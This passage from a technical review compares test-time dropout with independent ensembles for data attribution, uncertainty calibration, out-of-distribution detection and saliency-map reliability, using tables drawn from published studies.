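If *c* is 4 and two members reach an LDS of 0.30, ten members should reach about 0.44 and an unlimited number about 0.52. The paper converts the result to rank correlation by assuming that predictions and outputs are jointly normal. Across 220 combinations of dataset, method and ensemble size, the average departure from that assumption was below 0.006.

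Forecasts based on two members came within 0.008 of the measured LDS on the image and question tasks and within 0.005 on Wikipedia text. The scores for TRAK on CIFAR-10 with one network per member were so noisy that its forecast used five members instead.

These tests used separately trained networks, not dropout masks. The GPT-2 networks in the attribution ensemble started from the same pre-trained model, but each was fine-tuned separately.

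### A ceiling for one masked network

The same kind of curve can describe repeated masked passes on a fixed set of networks:

LDS(*D*) ≈ *L* / √(1 + *k*/*D*).

Here *L* is the upper limit that those networks would approach with unlimited masks, and *k* measures the noise of a single round of masks. For TRAK, *k* includes noise from the random projection, which also changes with every pass.

The MNIST comparison by Deng and colleagues gives LDS values for 10 and 25 masks, just enough to solve for *k* and *L*. For one network, *k* ≈ 17 and *L* ≈ 0.41. The table shows the same calculation for three and five networks.

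| Networks | LDS, 10 masks each | LDS, 25 masks each | Estimated ceiling | Masks per network to reach 90% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.249 | 0.316 | 0.41 | 73 |
| 3 | 0.399 | 0.458 | 0.52 | 29 |
| 5 | 0.457 | 0.502 | 0.54 | 17 |

On this estimate, one network would reach about 0.35 with 50 masks and 0.38 with 100. Its ceiling would be close to 0.413, the value five networks reached with dropout off and 25 projections each. Three networks with 25 masks each already exceed that ceiling, so at that point training another network helps more than adding any number of masks.

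The ceiling is uncertain. An LDS of 0.306 or 0.326 with 25 masks, instead of 0.316, would have changed the estimate to 0.38 or 0.45, respectively. The formula also describes a plain average, which matches TRAK only approximately because TRAK averages two quantities separately and then multiplies them.

The published results for passes with dropout off include a third value, which allows a partial check of the curve's shape. A curve through the results for 10 and 25 passes on one network predicts an LDS of 0.150 for a single pass, but the actual value was 0.122, so the shape is only approximately right. Still, that curve levels off at about 0.22, little more than half the ceiling for masked passes. Masks therefore seem to raise the level that one network can reach, as well as averaging out projection noise.

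Fitting the three ceilings and the three slopes together also gives a rough estimate of *b*/*a*. The noise from masks and projections is 20 to 35 times the noise from the seed. If training took 100 times as long as a masked pass, the most efficient choice would be about 50 masks per network, more than in the earlier example because TRAK's individual passes are so noisy.

### Estimating a spread takes more passes

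For uncertainty, the spread of the outputs is itself the result, and a spread is harder to estimate than an average. If the masked outputs are roughly normally distributed, the relative error of their standard deviation is about

1 / √(2(*D* − 1)).

This is 35% with 5 passes, 24% with 10, 10% with 50, 7% with 100 and 5% with 200.

Suppose the probability of "cat" has a true standard deviation of 0.04 across masks. After ten passes, the average probability has a standard error of 0.013, which is precise enough for most purposes, but the estimated standard deviation could easily be 0.03 or 0.05. It would take far more than ten passes to tell which of two photographs has the larger standard deviation if the two differ by a fifth.

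Using few passes also biases the uncertainty estimate downward. The variance formula from Gal and Ghahramani's method divides by the number of passes, *D*, which makes the variance due to masks 10% too low on average with ten passes and 2% too low with 50. Dividing by *D* − 1 corrects this. With few passes, the entropy calculation also underestimates epistemic uncertainty, because the entropy of the averaged prediction tends to rise as passes are added.

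The error can be much larger when the outputs are far from normally distributed. In the one-weight model with a 10% dropout rate, each pass has a 10% chance of outputting 0 and otherwise always outputs the same value. There is a 35% chance that none of ten passes outputs 0, which would make the estimated spread zero. With 50 passes, the chance is about 0.5%. The error is usually smaller for outputs that depend on many units.

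### Where the gains level off in practice

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) found little benefit beyond 10 passes for a network that marks blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The network applied dropout only near the output, at a rate of 30%. AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen misclassified pixel has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correctly classified one, was 0.811 with 5 passes, 0.836 with 10, 0.832 with 20 and 0.838 with 30. Going from 10 to 30 passes tripled the running time and raised AUROC by only 0.002.

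An ensemble of five independent networks scored 0.833, so ten masked passes appear to match it. But the paper's main results give only 0.722 for 30 masked passes at the same dropout rate, with the ensemble still at 0.833. The plateau is therefore more believable than the tie with the ensemble. Maganti separately retrained the network on different parts of the training set, and AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.83, so the choice between 10 and 30 passes matters little by comparison.

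For a given network, independently drawn masks give independent samples. Maganti also suggests that 30 passes count for fewer than 30 independent samples because any two masks leave many of the same units on, but this seems mistaken. The overlap only makes the outputs more alike, which makes *b* smaller. The passes do share the trained network, but the variance *a* already accounts for that.

Depth estimation needed somewhat more passes. Rodríguez-Puigvert, Martínez-Cantín and Civera (2021), in *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth*, predicted the distance to every point in an image, with dropout rates of 30% and 50%. On synthetic indoor scenes, results improved only slightly after 18 passes. On real indoor photographs, dropout kept improving until about 32 passes, and independent ensembles until about 18 networks.

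*Evaluating Uncertainty Estimation Methods on 3D Semantic Segmentation of Point Clouds* (Bhandary K, Hochgeschwender and colleagues, 2020) tested combinations of dropout rates from 5% to 40% and 5 to 30 passes. The network labels every point in a laser scan of a street as road, car, person and so on. Extra passes helped more at higher dropout rates, but accuracy was best at 10% and dropped significantly at 40%. Entropy rose slightly with the number of passes, as expected from the bias described above. Independent ensembles improved little beyond 8 to 10 networks.

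Dutta and colleagues tested up to 250 passes and found that image quality and average spread levelled off at around 100. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) used 200 passes to classify artificial points in two dimensions, and using 50 or 500 instead made no significant difference.

| Study | Dropout rate | Measured quantity | Where gains levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|
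| Maganti | 30% | Ranking of pixels by uncertainty | About 10 passes |
| Rodríguez-Puigvert and colleagues | 30% and 50% | Depth error and quality of the uncertainty | About 18 or 32, depending on the dataset |
| Bhandary K and colleagues | 5% to 40% | Accuracy of labels and quality of the uncertainty | Larger gains from extra passes at higher rates |
| Dutta and colleagues | 10% | Image quality and average spread | About 100 |
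| Grefsrud and colleagues | 30% | Class probabilities and their spread | No significant change between 50 and 500 |

The dropout rate explains part of the variation in how many passes are needed. In the one-weight model with a fixed weight, the variance between masks is proportional to (1 − *q*)/*q*, which is 0.11 at a 10% rate and 0.67 at 40%. An average at the higher rate therefore needs six times as many passes for the same precision. This fits the street scans, but not the image task of Dutta and colleagues, which used a low rate yet took the most passes to plateau.

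The measured quantity probably matters more there. Image quality depends on the exact value of every pixel, so even a little remaining noise lowers it. Dropout in that network also removed whole channels, each affecting large parts of the image, which may have made single passes noisier. AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, and a 24% error in each spread changes that order little if the spreads of correctly and incorrectly predicted pixels differ several-fold.

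Averaging over a test set also hides noise in the individual spreads, which may be why Grefsrud and colleagues saw no change between 50 and 500 passes. They report no test below 50, so the curve could have levelled off much earlier. The studies also don't share a threshold for when a curve has levelled off, so their figures of 10, 18 and 32 passes are only roughly comparable.

### A precise spread can still be wrong

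Grefsrud and colleagues also tested points far from their training data. Most of the data lay within 20 or 30 units of the centre, and the test points lay 80 to 120 or 700 to 1,000 units away. The training data gave no basis for confident predictions there, yet the spread across masks was close to zero. Ensembles of 20 independent networks had the same problem. The probabilities of ReLU networks tend towards zero or one far from the data, and if they tend towards the same extreme in every member, the spread vanishes. Running 500 passes would only measure that near-zero spread more precisely.

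Where dropout is applied can matter as much as the number of passes. In the network of Rodríguez-Puigvert and colleagues, an encoder condenses the photograph and a decoder turns the result into a depth map. On the synthetic scenes, with dropout throughout the decoder, adding the spread across masks made calibration worse than with a single pass. Dropout only near the junction between encoder and decoder produced too little variation. Dropout throughout the encoder gave the best results among the masked versions. The higher dropout rate usually improved calibration but made the depth estimates less accurate. Once the curves have flattened, testing another rate or position on held-out data is likely to help more than doubling the number of passes.

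## How good are the uncertainty estimates beside those of independent models?

On standard image benchmarks, test-time dropout usually gives better uncertainty estimates than a single ordinary network but worse ones than an independent ensemble. Much of its advantage over a single network comes from being less overconfident, and on data similar to the training data, a far simpler correction works almost as well. In three applied studies from 2026, dropout matched or beat ensembles on at least some measures, but two of those studies did not use the standard ensemble method.

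### The first comparison

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared ensembles of five networks with dropout on ten regression datasets, taking the dropout results from Gal and Ghahramani's paper. The ensembles had better log-likelihood on eight datasets, though on two of those the difference was well within the margin of error. Dropout had smaller root-mean-square error on eight of the ten.

The log-likelihood result is partly due to a difference in design. Each network in the ensemble predicted both a value and the variance of the noise around it, and was trained to maximise the log-likelihood of the data given both. The ensemble could therefore predict a wider range for noisy inputs even when its members agreed, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's method assumes the same noise variance for every input. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues believe that training for log-likelihood instead of squared error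 also explains their ensembles' larger errors.

The classification experiments used equal numbers of networks and dropout masks. On handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers, the ensembles had lower error rates and better log-likelihoods and Brier scores than dropout. Using equal numbers makes the running time equal but ignores the extra training an ensemble needs, and a dropout user would normally run more masks than the number of networks anyone would train.

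The digit classifiers were also shown images of letters, for which no answer could be right. The entropy of the ensemble's prediction rose quickly with the number of networks. Dropout's entropy rose much more slowly with the number of masks, and it still classified some letters as digits with near certainty. On a mixture of digits and letters, dropout made many mistakes even among its most confident predictions.

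### When the data shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known comparison under dataset shift, where the data a model meets in use differ from the data it was trained on. For photographs, they used 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each. For a dataset of 37 million examples used to predict clicks on online advertisements, they simulated shift by replacing some of the categories that describe each example with random ones. On these datasets they compared ten independent networks with 128 dropout masks on one network.

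They also included temperature scaling, another remedy for overconfidence that needs little computation. It divides a network's class scores by a number *T*, the temperature, before the softmax. If the scores are 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.88. With *T* = 2, the scores become 1 and 0, and the probability falls to 0.73. The highest-scoring class stays the same. The user chooses the *T* that gives the best log-likelihood on held-out examples.

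The table gives the median result over all the shifted versions of each dataset. Lower is better throughout.

| Data and measure | Single network | Single network, temperature-scaled | Dropout | Independent ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Brier score | 0.425 | 0.392 | 0.349 | 0.299 |
| CIFAR-10, calibration error | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet, Brier score | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.667 |
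| ImageNet, calibration error | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Ad clicks, Brier score | 0.385 | 0.391 | 0.373 | 0.366 |
| Ad clicks, calibration error | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, dropout achieved about 60% of the ensemble's improvement in Brier score, and its median calibration error was about as low as the ensemble's. The ensemble was better calibrated in the harder cases, with a 75th-percentile calibration error of 0.110 across the corrupted versions, compared with 0.174 for dropout.

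On ImageNet, dropout had a lower calibration error than a single network but a worse Brier score. Its confidence was closer to its accuracy, but its predictions were less informative. Ovadia and colleagues tuned the training settings of every method on the other datasets but not on ImageNet, so an unsuitable dropout rate is one possible cause of the worse score. They write that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling on images, which is true of the calibration errors here but not of the ImageNet Brier scores.

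The ad-click data are the main exception to the ensemble's lead. Dropout had the better Brier score once random replacements affected more than about 60% of the categories, and it had the lowest median calibration error. The ensemble again did best on news articles and bacterial DNA.

Doubling the number of filters in the CIFAR-10 networks did not improve single networks or dropout under medium or strong corruption, so the ensemble's lead there is not simply due to having more weights. Dropout applied only before the last layer produced less uncertainty on shifted and unfamiliar data than dropout throughout the network, and on the news articles it did worse than a single network without dropout.

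### How many independent networks is dropout worth?

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, studied test images similar to the training data and argued that researchers should compare log-likelihoods only after temperature scaling. An overconfident network gets a poor log-likelihood because confident mistakes lower it sharply. Averaging over dropout masks improves the log-likelihood by softening the probabilities, but dividing the class scores by a suitable temperature *T* also improves it and needs no extra passes. Without temperature scaling, a comparison can reward a method for a correction that any of its rivals could have made with little extra computation, and this can even change which method ranks first.

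Ashukha and colleagues therefore tuned the temperature *T* separately for each method. They split the test set randomly in half, chose *T* on one half, measured log-likelihood on the other, and then swapped the halves. The calibrated log-likelihood is the average over five repetitions of this procedure.

They then converted it into a more intuitive unit, the deep ensemble equivalent, which is the size of independent ensemble that performs as well as the method under test. For a method that averages *D* samples, it is

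DEE(*D*) = the smallest *l* ≥ 1 for which CLL_ensemble(*l*) ≥ CLL_method(*D*),

where CLL is the average calibrated log-likelihood. Straight lines between whole numbers of networks allow fractional answers. Suppose one network has a calibrated log-likelihood of −0.20 and an ensemble of two has −0.15. A method that reaches −0.18 has covered 40% of the distance, so its deep ensemble equivalent is 1.4.

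Dropout received these scores:

| Network and data | Dropout rate | 5 masks | 10 masks | 50 masks | 100 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Using 100 masks performed no better than one and a half independent networks. For VGG16 the masks added practically nothing, since a single network with dropout off scored 1.1 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CIFAR-100. VGG16 had dropout at only two points near the output, because adding it elsewhere made the network worse. The WideResNet with dropout was trained for 400 epochs and the networks in the ensemble for 300, so part of its small gain may come from the longer training.

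Ashukha and colleagues did not test dropout on ImageNet. They did test two other methods that sample weights around one trained solution, and 50 samples from these were worth 1.2 and 1.0 independent networks. Dropout therefore seems unlikely to score high there, but this evidence is only indirect.

Even the small gain for WideResNet was easy to reproduce without dropout masks. Ashukha and colleagues averaged a single network's predictions over ten randomly cropped and flipped copies of each CIFAR-10 image and got a calibrated log-likelihood of −0.114. They got the same value when they also used dropout masks in the ten passes.

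These scores are well below the two or more networks that the earlier calculation gave for TRAK with 25 masks. A single network's result was much noisier in that case. The scores also apply only to familiar data. A temperature chosen on familiar images no longer fits when the data shift. In Ovadia and colleagues' experiments, dropout clearly beat temperature scaling on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, so the masks provided a benefit there that a fixed temperature could not.

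### The comparison in 2026

Zamyatin and colleagues repeated this kind of test in January 2026 with ResNet-18, a residual network, trained on CIFAR-10. They compared one network, four dropout masks at a 10% rate, and four independent networks, and averaged each result over five random seeds. The corrupted images have the highest of the five levels of corruption.

| Test images | Measure | Single network | Dropout | Independent ensemble |
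|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 94.1% | 93.6% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Negative log-likelihood | 0.237 | 0.210 | 0.152 |
| CIFAR-10 | Calibration error | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 55.8% | 57.8% | 57.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Negative log-likelihood | 2.545 | 2.054 | 1.682 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Calibration error | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.206 |
| SVHN | AUROC for detection | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.924 |
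| SVHN | Unfamiliar images accepted | 31.8% | 32.4% | 19.9% |

Lower values are better for negative log-likelihood, calibration error and the share of unfamiliar images accepted. Dropout achieved about a third of the ensemble's improvement in log-likelihood on familiar images and somewhat more than half on corrupted ones. On corrupted images, it was as accurate as the ensemble but more overconfident. Neither method's confidence was trustworthy on those images, since even the ensemble's differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average.

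The SVHN test measured whether low confidence could separate house numbers from familiar images. AUROC here is the probability that a random familiar image receives higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is chance. The last row uses a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. Dropout was no better than a single network on either measure.

The detector used only the highest averaged probability, not the disagreement between masks. That disagreement was five to six times as large on SVHN as on CIFAR-10, so it might have made a better detector, but Zamyatin and colleagues did not report testing this.

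The way dropout was applied also put it at a disadvantage. The network was trained without dropout, which was switched on only for testing. The paper calls this common practice, but the arguments for trusting masked copies depend on the network having learned to work with missing units. Dropout was also tested with only four masks and without temperature scaling. A fairer trial might narrow the gap, although the methods rank in the same order on familiar images as in the two older benchmarks.

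A single network can achieve a low calibration error without an ensemble of any kind. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) reports an error of 0.010 for a network that compares each input with learned class prototypes and then applies temperature scaling. Ten other methods, including dropout, had errors between 0.044 and 0.102. None of the ten was an ensemble of independent models, so these results help in judging dropout's value but don't show how it compares with such ensembles.

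### Studies in which dropout did as well or better

People can control a device by imagining movements while electrodes on the scalp record their brain activity. A classifier trained on a few of these movements should be more uncertain when the user does something else. Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, tested this by leaving one of four imagined movements out of training and checking whether its recordings received higher uncertainty than recordings of the other three. They repeated the test for each movement and each participant.

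They used 50 masks against five independent networks and measured uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged prediction. The table shows the median AUROC.

| Dataset | Participants | Recordings per class, per person | Single network | Dropout | Independent ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNCI2014 | 9 | 144 | 0.547 | 0.597 | 0.542 |
| Schirrmeister2017 | 12 | 120 | 0.545 | 0.737 | 0.580 |
| Stieger2021 | 62 | 450 | 0.665 | 0.679 | 0.686 |

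Dropout was ahead on the two datasets with fewer recordings per person, by a wide margin on one, while the ensemble was slightly ahead on the largest dataset. In a statistical model of all three datasets, dropout significantly outperformed every other method. The ensemble was slightly better at the main task of telling the known classes apart.

This is the strongest of the three results in dropout's favour, because it covers many participants and uses a standard ensemble. Detection was still weak, since an AUROC of 0.6 is not far above chance. Mulder and colleagues also found that both methods worked much better for people whose known movements were easy to classify.

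*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* trains networks that each replace a bumper-beam crash simulation lasting about 15 minutes. It trains them on 85 simulations that differ only in the thickness of two steel parts, and tests them on five more.

One network learned its dropout rates with Concrete Dropout and was run with 50 dropout masks. It was compared with an ensemble of ten networks without dropout. Both methods predicted the movement of one point on the beam at 101 moments during the crash, with a band of two standard deviations on each side of the prediction. About 95% of the true values should fall inside the band.

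| Measure | Dropout | Independent ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| True values inside the band | 100% | 42% |
| Average width of the band | 13.8 mm | 7.7 mm |
| Average prediction error | 4.5% | 2.9% |
| Training runs | 1 | 10 |

Dropout achieved full coverage with a tenth of the training runs. But the 101 moments in one crash depend strongly on each other, so the five held-out crashes are closer to five observations than to 505. Full coverage also exceeds the 95% target, so the bands may be too wide.

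An uncertainty band should be wider where the prediction is worse, but the dropout bands show little of this pattern. The worst-predicted crash did have the widest band, but the crash with the median error had the narrowest. Across the five crashes, the rank correlation between band width and error is only 0.2 for dropout. It is 0.7 for the ensemble, partly because one badly trained member increased both the width and the average error in some crashes.

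Ladislaus, Olatunji and Buol (2026), in *The Vote Hides the Failure*, added artificial noise to heart recordings and compared the calibration of ensembles and dropout for two murmur classifiers. For a convolutional network, the average calibration error was 0.314 with an ensemble and 0.328 with ten dropout masks. For a recurrent network, which processes a recording step by step, it was 0.222 with the ensemble and 0.210 with dropout. Within each network, the same method had the lower error for every type and strength of noise.

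The better method thus depended on the network. Switching from the convolutional network to the recurrent one also reduced the calibration error by about 0.1, roughly eight times the difference between the two uncertainty methods. All four errors are high, so a clinic could not take either method's probabilities at face value.

### What could explain the split?

One possible explanation for the mixed results is the amount of training data. Dropout did best with about a hundred recordings per class or 85 simulations, whereas CIFAR-10 has tens of thousands of training images. Within one brain-signal study, dropout's lead disappeared on the largest dataset, but that dataset also differed in its movements and in its participants, who had extensive training. Other results don't fit this explanation. Dropout overtook the ensemble on heavily shifted ad-click data with 37 million examples, and ensembles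 had the better log-likelihood on several small regression datasets.

Whether different seeds lead to different predictions may matter more. The crash problem is smooth and has only two variables, and nine of the ten networks reached almost the same error. Their predictions agreed, so the band was narrow even where they shared a bias. Dropout masks still produce a spread in such a case, because some units always drop out. That spread does not necessarily reflect the uncertainty that remains given the data, but it can be wide enough to cover a shared error.

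The dropout rate sets the size of that spread, so tuning probably matters, though no study here varies the tuning alone. In Ovadia and colleagues' image tests, dropout did well on CIFAR-10, where they tuned the settings, and badly on ImageNet, where they did not. Zamyatin and colleagues fixed their rates at 10%. The crash network learned its rates, but all 25 started at 10% and finished between 7.8% and 14.3%, so the starting value may still have influenced the width of the bands.

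The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking. Wider bands get higher coverage, and a band wide enough to contain every possible outcome would also score 100%. Calibration error doesn't measure how informative the predictions are, so dropout could improve it on ImageNet while making the Brier score worse. Ashukha and colleagues add that the usual estimate of calibration error is biased by an amount that can differ between models. The heart study's gap of 0.012 is therefore hard to interpret.

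They also warn against comparing models by how well their uncertainty estimates detect their own mistakes. Each model makes different mistakes, so the detection task differs between models, and a model with many obvious errors can score well. This objection applies to the 2026 segmentation study, in which ten masks seemed to match an ensemble, but not to the brain-signal study, where the unfamiliar recordings were the same for every method.

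Some of the ensembles were weaker than they could have been. The crash ensemble estimated uncertainty only from disagreement between its members, which did not predict variances of their own. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had shown on a toy problem that this gives worse uncertainty estimates than training each network to predict a variance. The dropout network did not predict a variance either, so the comparison was even, but it did not test the full ensemble method.

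In the heart study, the four networks in the ensemble were trained on different parts of the data, whereas the standard method trains every member on all of it. Dropout was also at a disadvantage, because Ladislaus and colleagues added it to the convolutional network only before the last layer, a placement that Ovadia and colleagues had found to work poorly. This may be why the ensemble did better than dropout on that network.

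A more decisive experiment would tune the dropout rate, train the ensemble by the standard recipe, recalibrate both methods on the same held-out data and vary the size of the training set. Until someone runs it, the applied results justify testing dropout on a small or noisy problem, but not expecting it to outperform an ensemble.

### Deliberately manipulated inputs

An attacker can alter an image so slightly that people notice nothing but the network misclassifies it. One simple method moves every pixel a small distance *ε* in whichever direction increases the loss:

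*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ loss).

Here ∇ₓ loss is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Unlike corruptions such as blur, this change is designed to exploit the network's weaknesses.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed using dropout to detect manipulated images. Their detector runs an image under many dropout masks and measures the variance of the outputs. They found that manipulated images tended to have higher variance, possibly because the wrong answer depends on a fragile combination of units, so switching some of them off changes the output more than it would for an ordinary image. They combined this variance with a measure of how unusual the image's internal features are for the predicted class.

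Such a detector is hard to compare fairly with one based on an ensemble. An attack computes a different altured image for each model, so the two detectors are tested on different images. Ashukha and colleagues caution that AUROC can also be misleading here. Later research showed that attackers who know about a dropout-based detector can often design inputs that fool the network while keeping the variance low, so low variance does not reliably indicate that an input is genuine.

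## Do dropout masks make saliency maps more reliable?

A user can average saliency maps over dropout masks and measure how much the maps vary. But no published study appears to show that this average matches the average over many independently trained networks. The variation between masks has also passed fewer basic tests than the variation between independently trained networks.

### From class score to saliency map

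A gradient saliency map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network and shows how strongly each pixel affects the score for one class. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) explain in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* that this should be the score before the softmax. With two classes, the gradient of the probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the gradients of the two scores. That factor is 0.25 when *p* = 0.5 but 0.0099 when *p* = 0.99, so a map based on probabilities fades as the network becomes confident. Averaging such maps over dropout masks would give the most weight to the masks under which the network is least confident.

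### Why equally accurate networks give different maps

Training corrects a network's outputs but does little to constrain its gradients. *SmoothGrad* (2017) suggests that much of the visible noise in saliency maps comes from "essentially meaningless local variations" in the gradient. Networks can also rely on different evidence. If two pixels always have the same value in the training photographs, one network may use the first and another the second, yet both will make the same predictions on similar photographs.

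Woerl and colleagues measured the effect with 30 ResNet-18 networks trained on ten ImageNet classes, all with accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each photograph, they divided the overall size of the average saliency map by the overall size of the standard deviation between networks. This signal-to-noise ratio averaged 0.59, so the noise was about 70% larger than the signal. Two deeper designs had lower ratios, and photographs that the networks classified well had no better ratios than the rest.

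Averaging over *I* independent networks multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by √*I*, so reducing the noise to a third of the signal would take about 26 networks. More elaborate methods did not remove the problem. Maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of the photograph, looked much cleaner but still varied with the training seed.

In a separate comparison, giving every network the same starting weights raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the rest of the training randomness matters too. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, varied one source of randomness at a time in pools of 100 networks. For pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input, they counted how many of the most important features the two maps shared. On three tabular datasets, changing the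 starting weights generally gave the least overlap. On two image datasets, the effects of changing the starting weights, the data order and the dropout masks used in training were more alike. Test-time dropout cannot vary any of these three because its masks are drawn after training.

Whether differences between seeds count as noise depends on what the map is for. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) notes that sensitivity to training helps when debugging a particular network but hinders the search for general patterns in the data. The average over dropout masks doesn't exactly fit either purpose, because it describes thinned copies of one network.

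### Mean, spread and coefficient of variation

The procedure for masked maps has four steps:

1. Turn on the dropout layers of the trained network and leave everything else in its normal test setting.
2. Choose one class and keep it for every pass. Otherwise, masks that change the prediction will produce maps of different outputs.
3. For each of *D* masks, make one forward and backward pass and store the map.
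4. For each pixel, compute the mean over the *D* maps, the standard deviation, and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

Here is the calculation for two pixels and four masks.

| | Mask 1 | Mask 2 | Mask 3 | Mask 4 | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Pixel B | 5 | −1 | 5 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

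Pixel A raises the score under every dropout mask, while pixel B raises it under some masks and lowers it under others. The coefficient of variation becomes very large when a pixel's mean effect across masks is close to zero, so pixels that hardly matter can look the most uncertain.

The spread across masks also reflects only one source of uncertainty. Different explanation methods can disagree substantially about the same trained network, as *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) notes, and sampling more masks will not reveal that disagreement.

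### Uncertain explanations and explanations of uncertainty

The standard deviation map shows how much an explanation changes between masks. A doctor faced with an uncertain diagnosis may instead want to know which parts of the scan make the network uncertain.

Suppose the numbers in the table are contributions that add up to the network's output. The output is then 9, 5, 9 and 5 under the four masks, with a variance of 4. The variances of the two pixels' contributions are 1 and 9, which add up to 10. The output varies less than that because the contributions partly cancel. Their covariance is −3, and the variance of a sum includes twice the covariance. If pixel B contributed 3, 1, 3 and 1 instead, both contributions would still vary, but the output would be 7 under every mask, with no uncertainty to explain.

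Some researchers use the variance of each pixel's contribution as that pixel's share of the uncertainty. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) adopts this approach from earlier work by Bley and colleagues, and notes that it is valid only if the explanation method is linear in the output and its contributions add up correctly. Even then, the individual variances leave out the covariances between contributions.

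*Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) traces epistemic uncertainty back to the input pixels. On CIFAR-10 images, blurring at most 5% of the pixels, chosen by this method, removed up to 85% of that uncertainty, compared with 80% for pixels chosen by the plain gradient of the uncertainty. The experiments used independent ensembles rather than dropout masks. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to output an amount of evidence for each class, then maps where evidence is missing and where it conflicts. This method needs neither an ensemble nor dropout masks.

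### Masks and ensembles on the same task

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, computed mean, standard deviation and coefficient-of-variation maps with test-time dropout and with ensembles of independent networks. They used a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and FER+, a set of facial-expression photographs, and a four-layer network for California house prices. They do not state how many dropout passes they ran or how many networks were in each ensemble.

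The image experiments used two explanation methods. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients during the backward pass, which gives cleaner saliency maps.

To judge the maps, they deleted pixels from most to least important and tracked the class score. If a map is good, the score falls quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. They also restored pixels to a noisy image, starting with the most important, and in that test a larger area is better. The table averages their published CIFAR-10 results over the ten classes.

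| Explanation method | Source of the maps | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | Dropout | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Guided backpropagation | Independent ensemble | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | Dropout | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Integrated gradients | Independent ensemble | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Dropout looks much better on deletion, but the class scores for the two methods presumably came from different models. A model whose score falls quickly when pixels are removed gets a low deletion area with almost any map. A fair comparison would test both maps on the same model. The study also doesn't report results for a single map with dropout off, so it can't show whether averaging helped.

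Ranking the pixels by standard deviation instead of mean barely changed the results. With guided backpropagation and dropout, the areas were 0.54 and 0.32. Pixels with a large average gradient apparently also vary most, so the standard deviation map would add little to the mean map.

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that guided backpropagation gives the most confident explanations, because its maps varied least. Low variation is a weak reason to trust the maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones, from the output layer down, and found that guided backpropagation maps did not change. A map that hardly depends on the weights will also hardly vary between dropout masks, whether or not it is right.

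### Sanity checks for the spread

In *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024) adapted those checks to explanation uncertainty. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the input side. In a second, they trained a network on shuffled labels. Both changes destroy useful information, so the spread of the explanations should increase. The house-price tests also used LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs near one input.

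| Data and source of the spread | Explanation method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, dropout | Guided backpropagation | Pass | Pass |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | Integrated gradients | Pass | Pass |
| House prices, dropout | Guided backpropagation | Pass | Fail |
| House prices, dropout | LIME | Fail | Pass |
| House prices, independent ensemble | Guided backpropagation | Pass | Pass |
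| House prices, independent ensemble | LIME | Pass | Pass |

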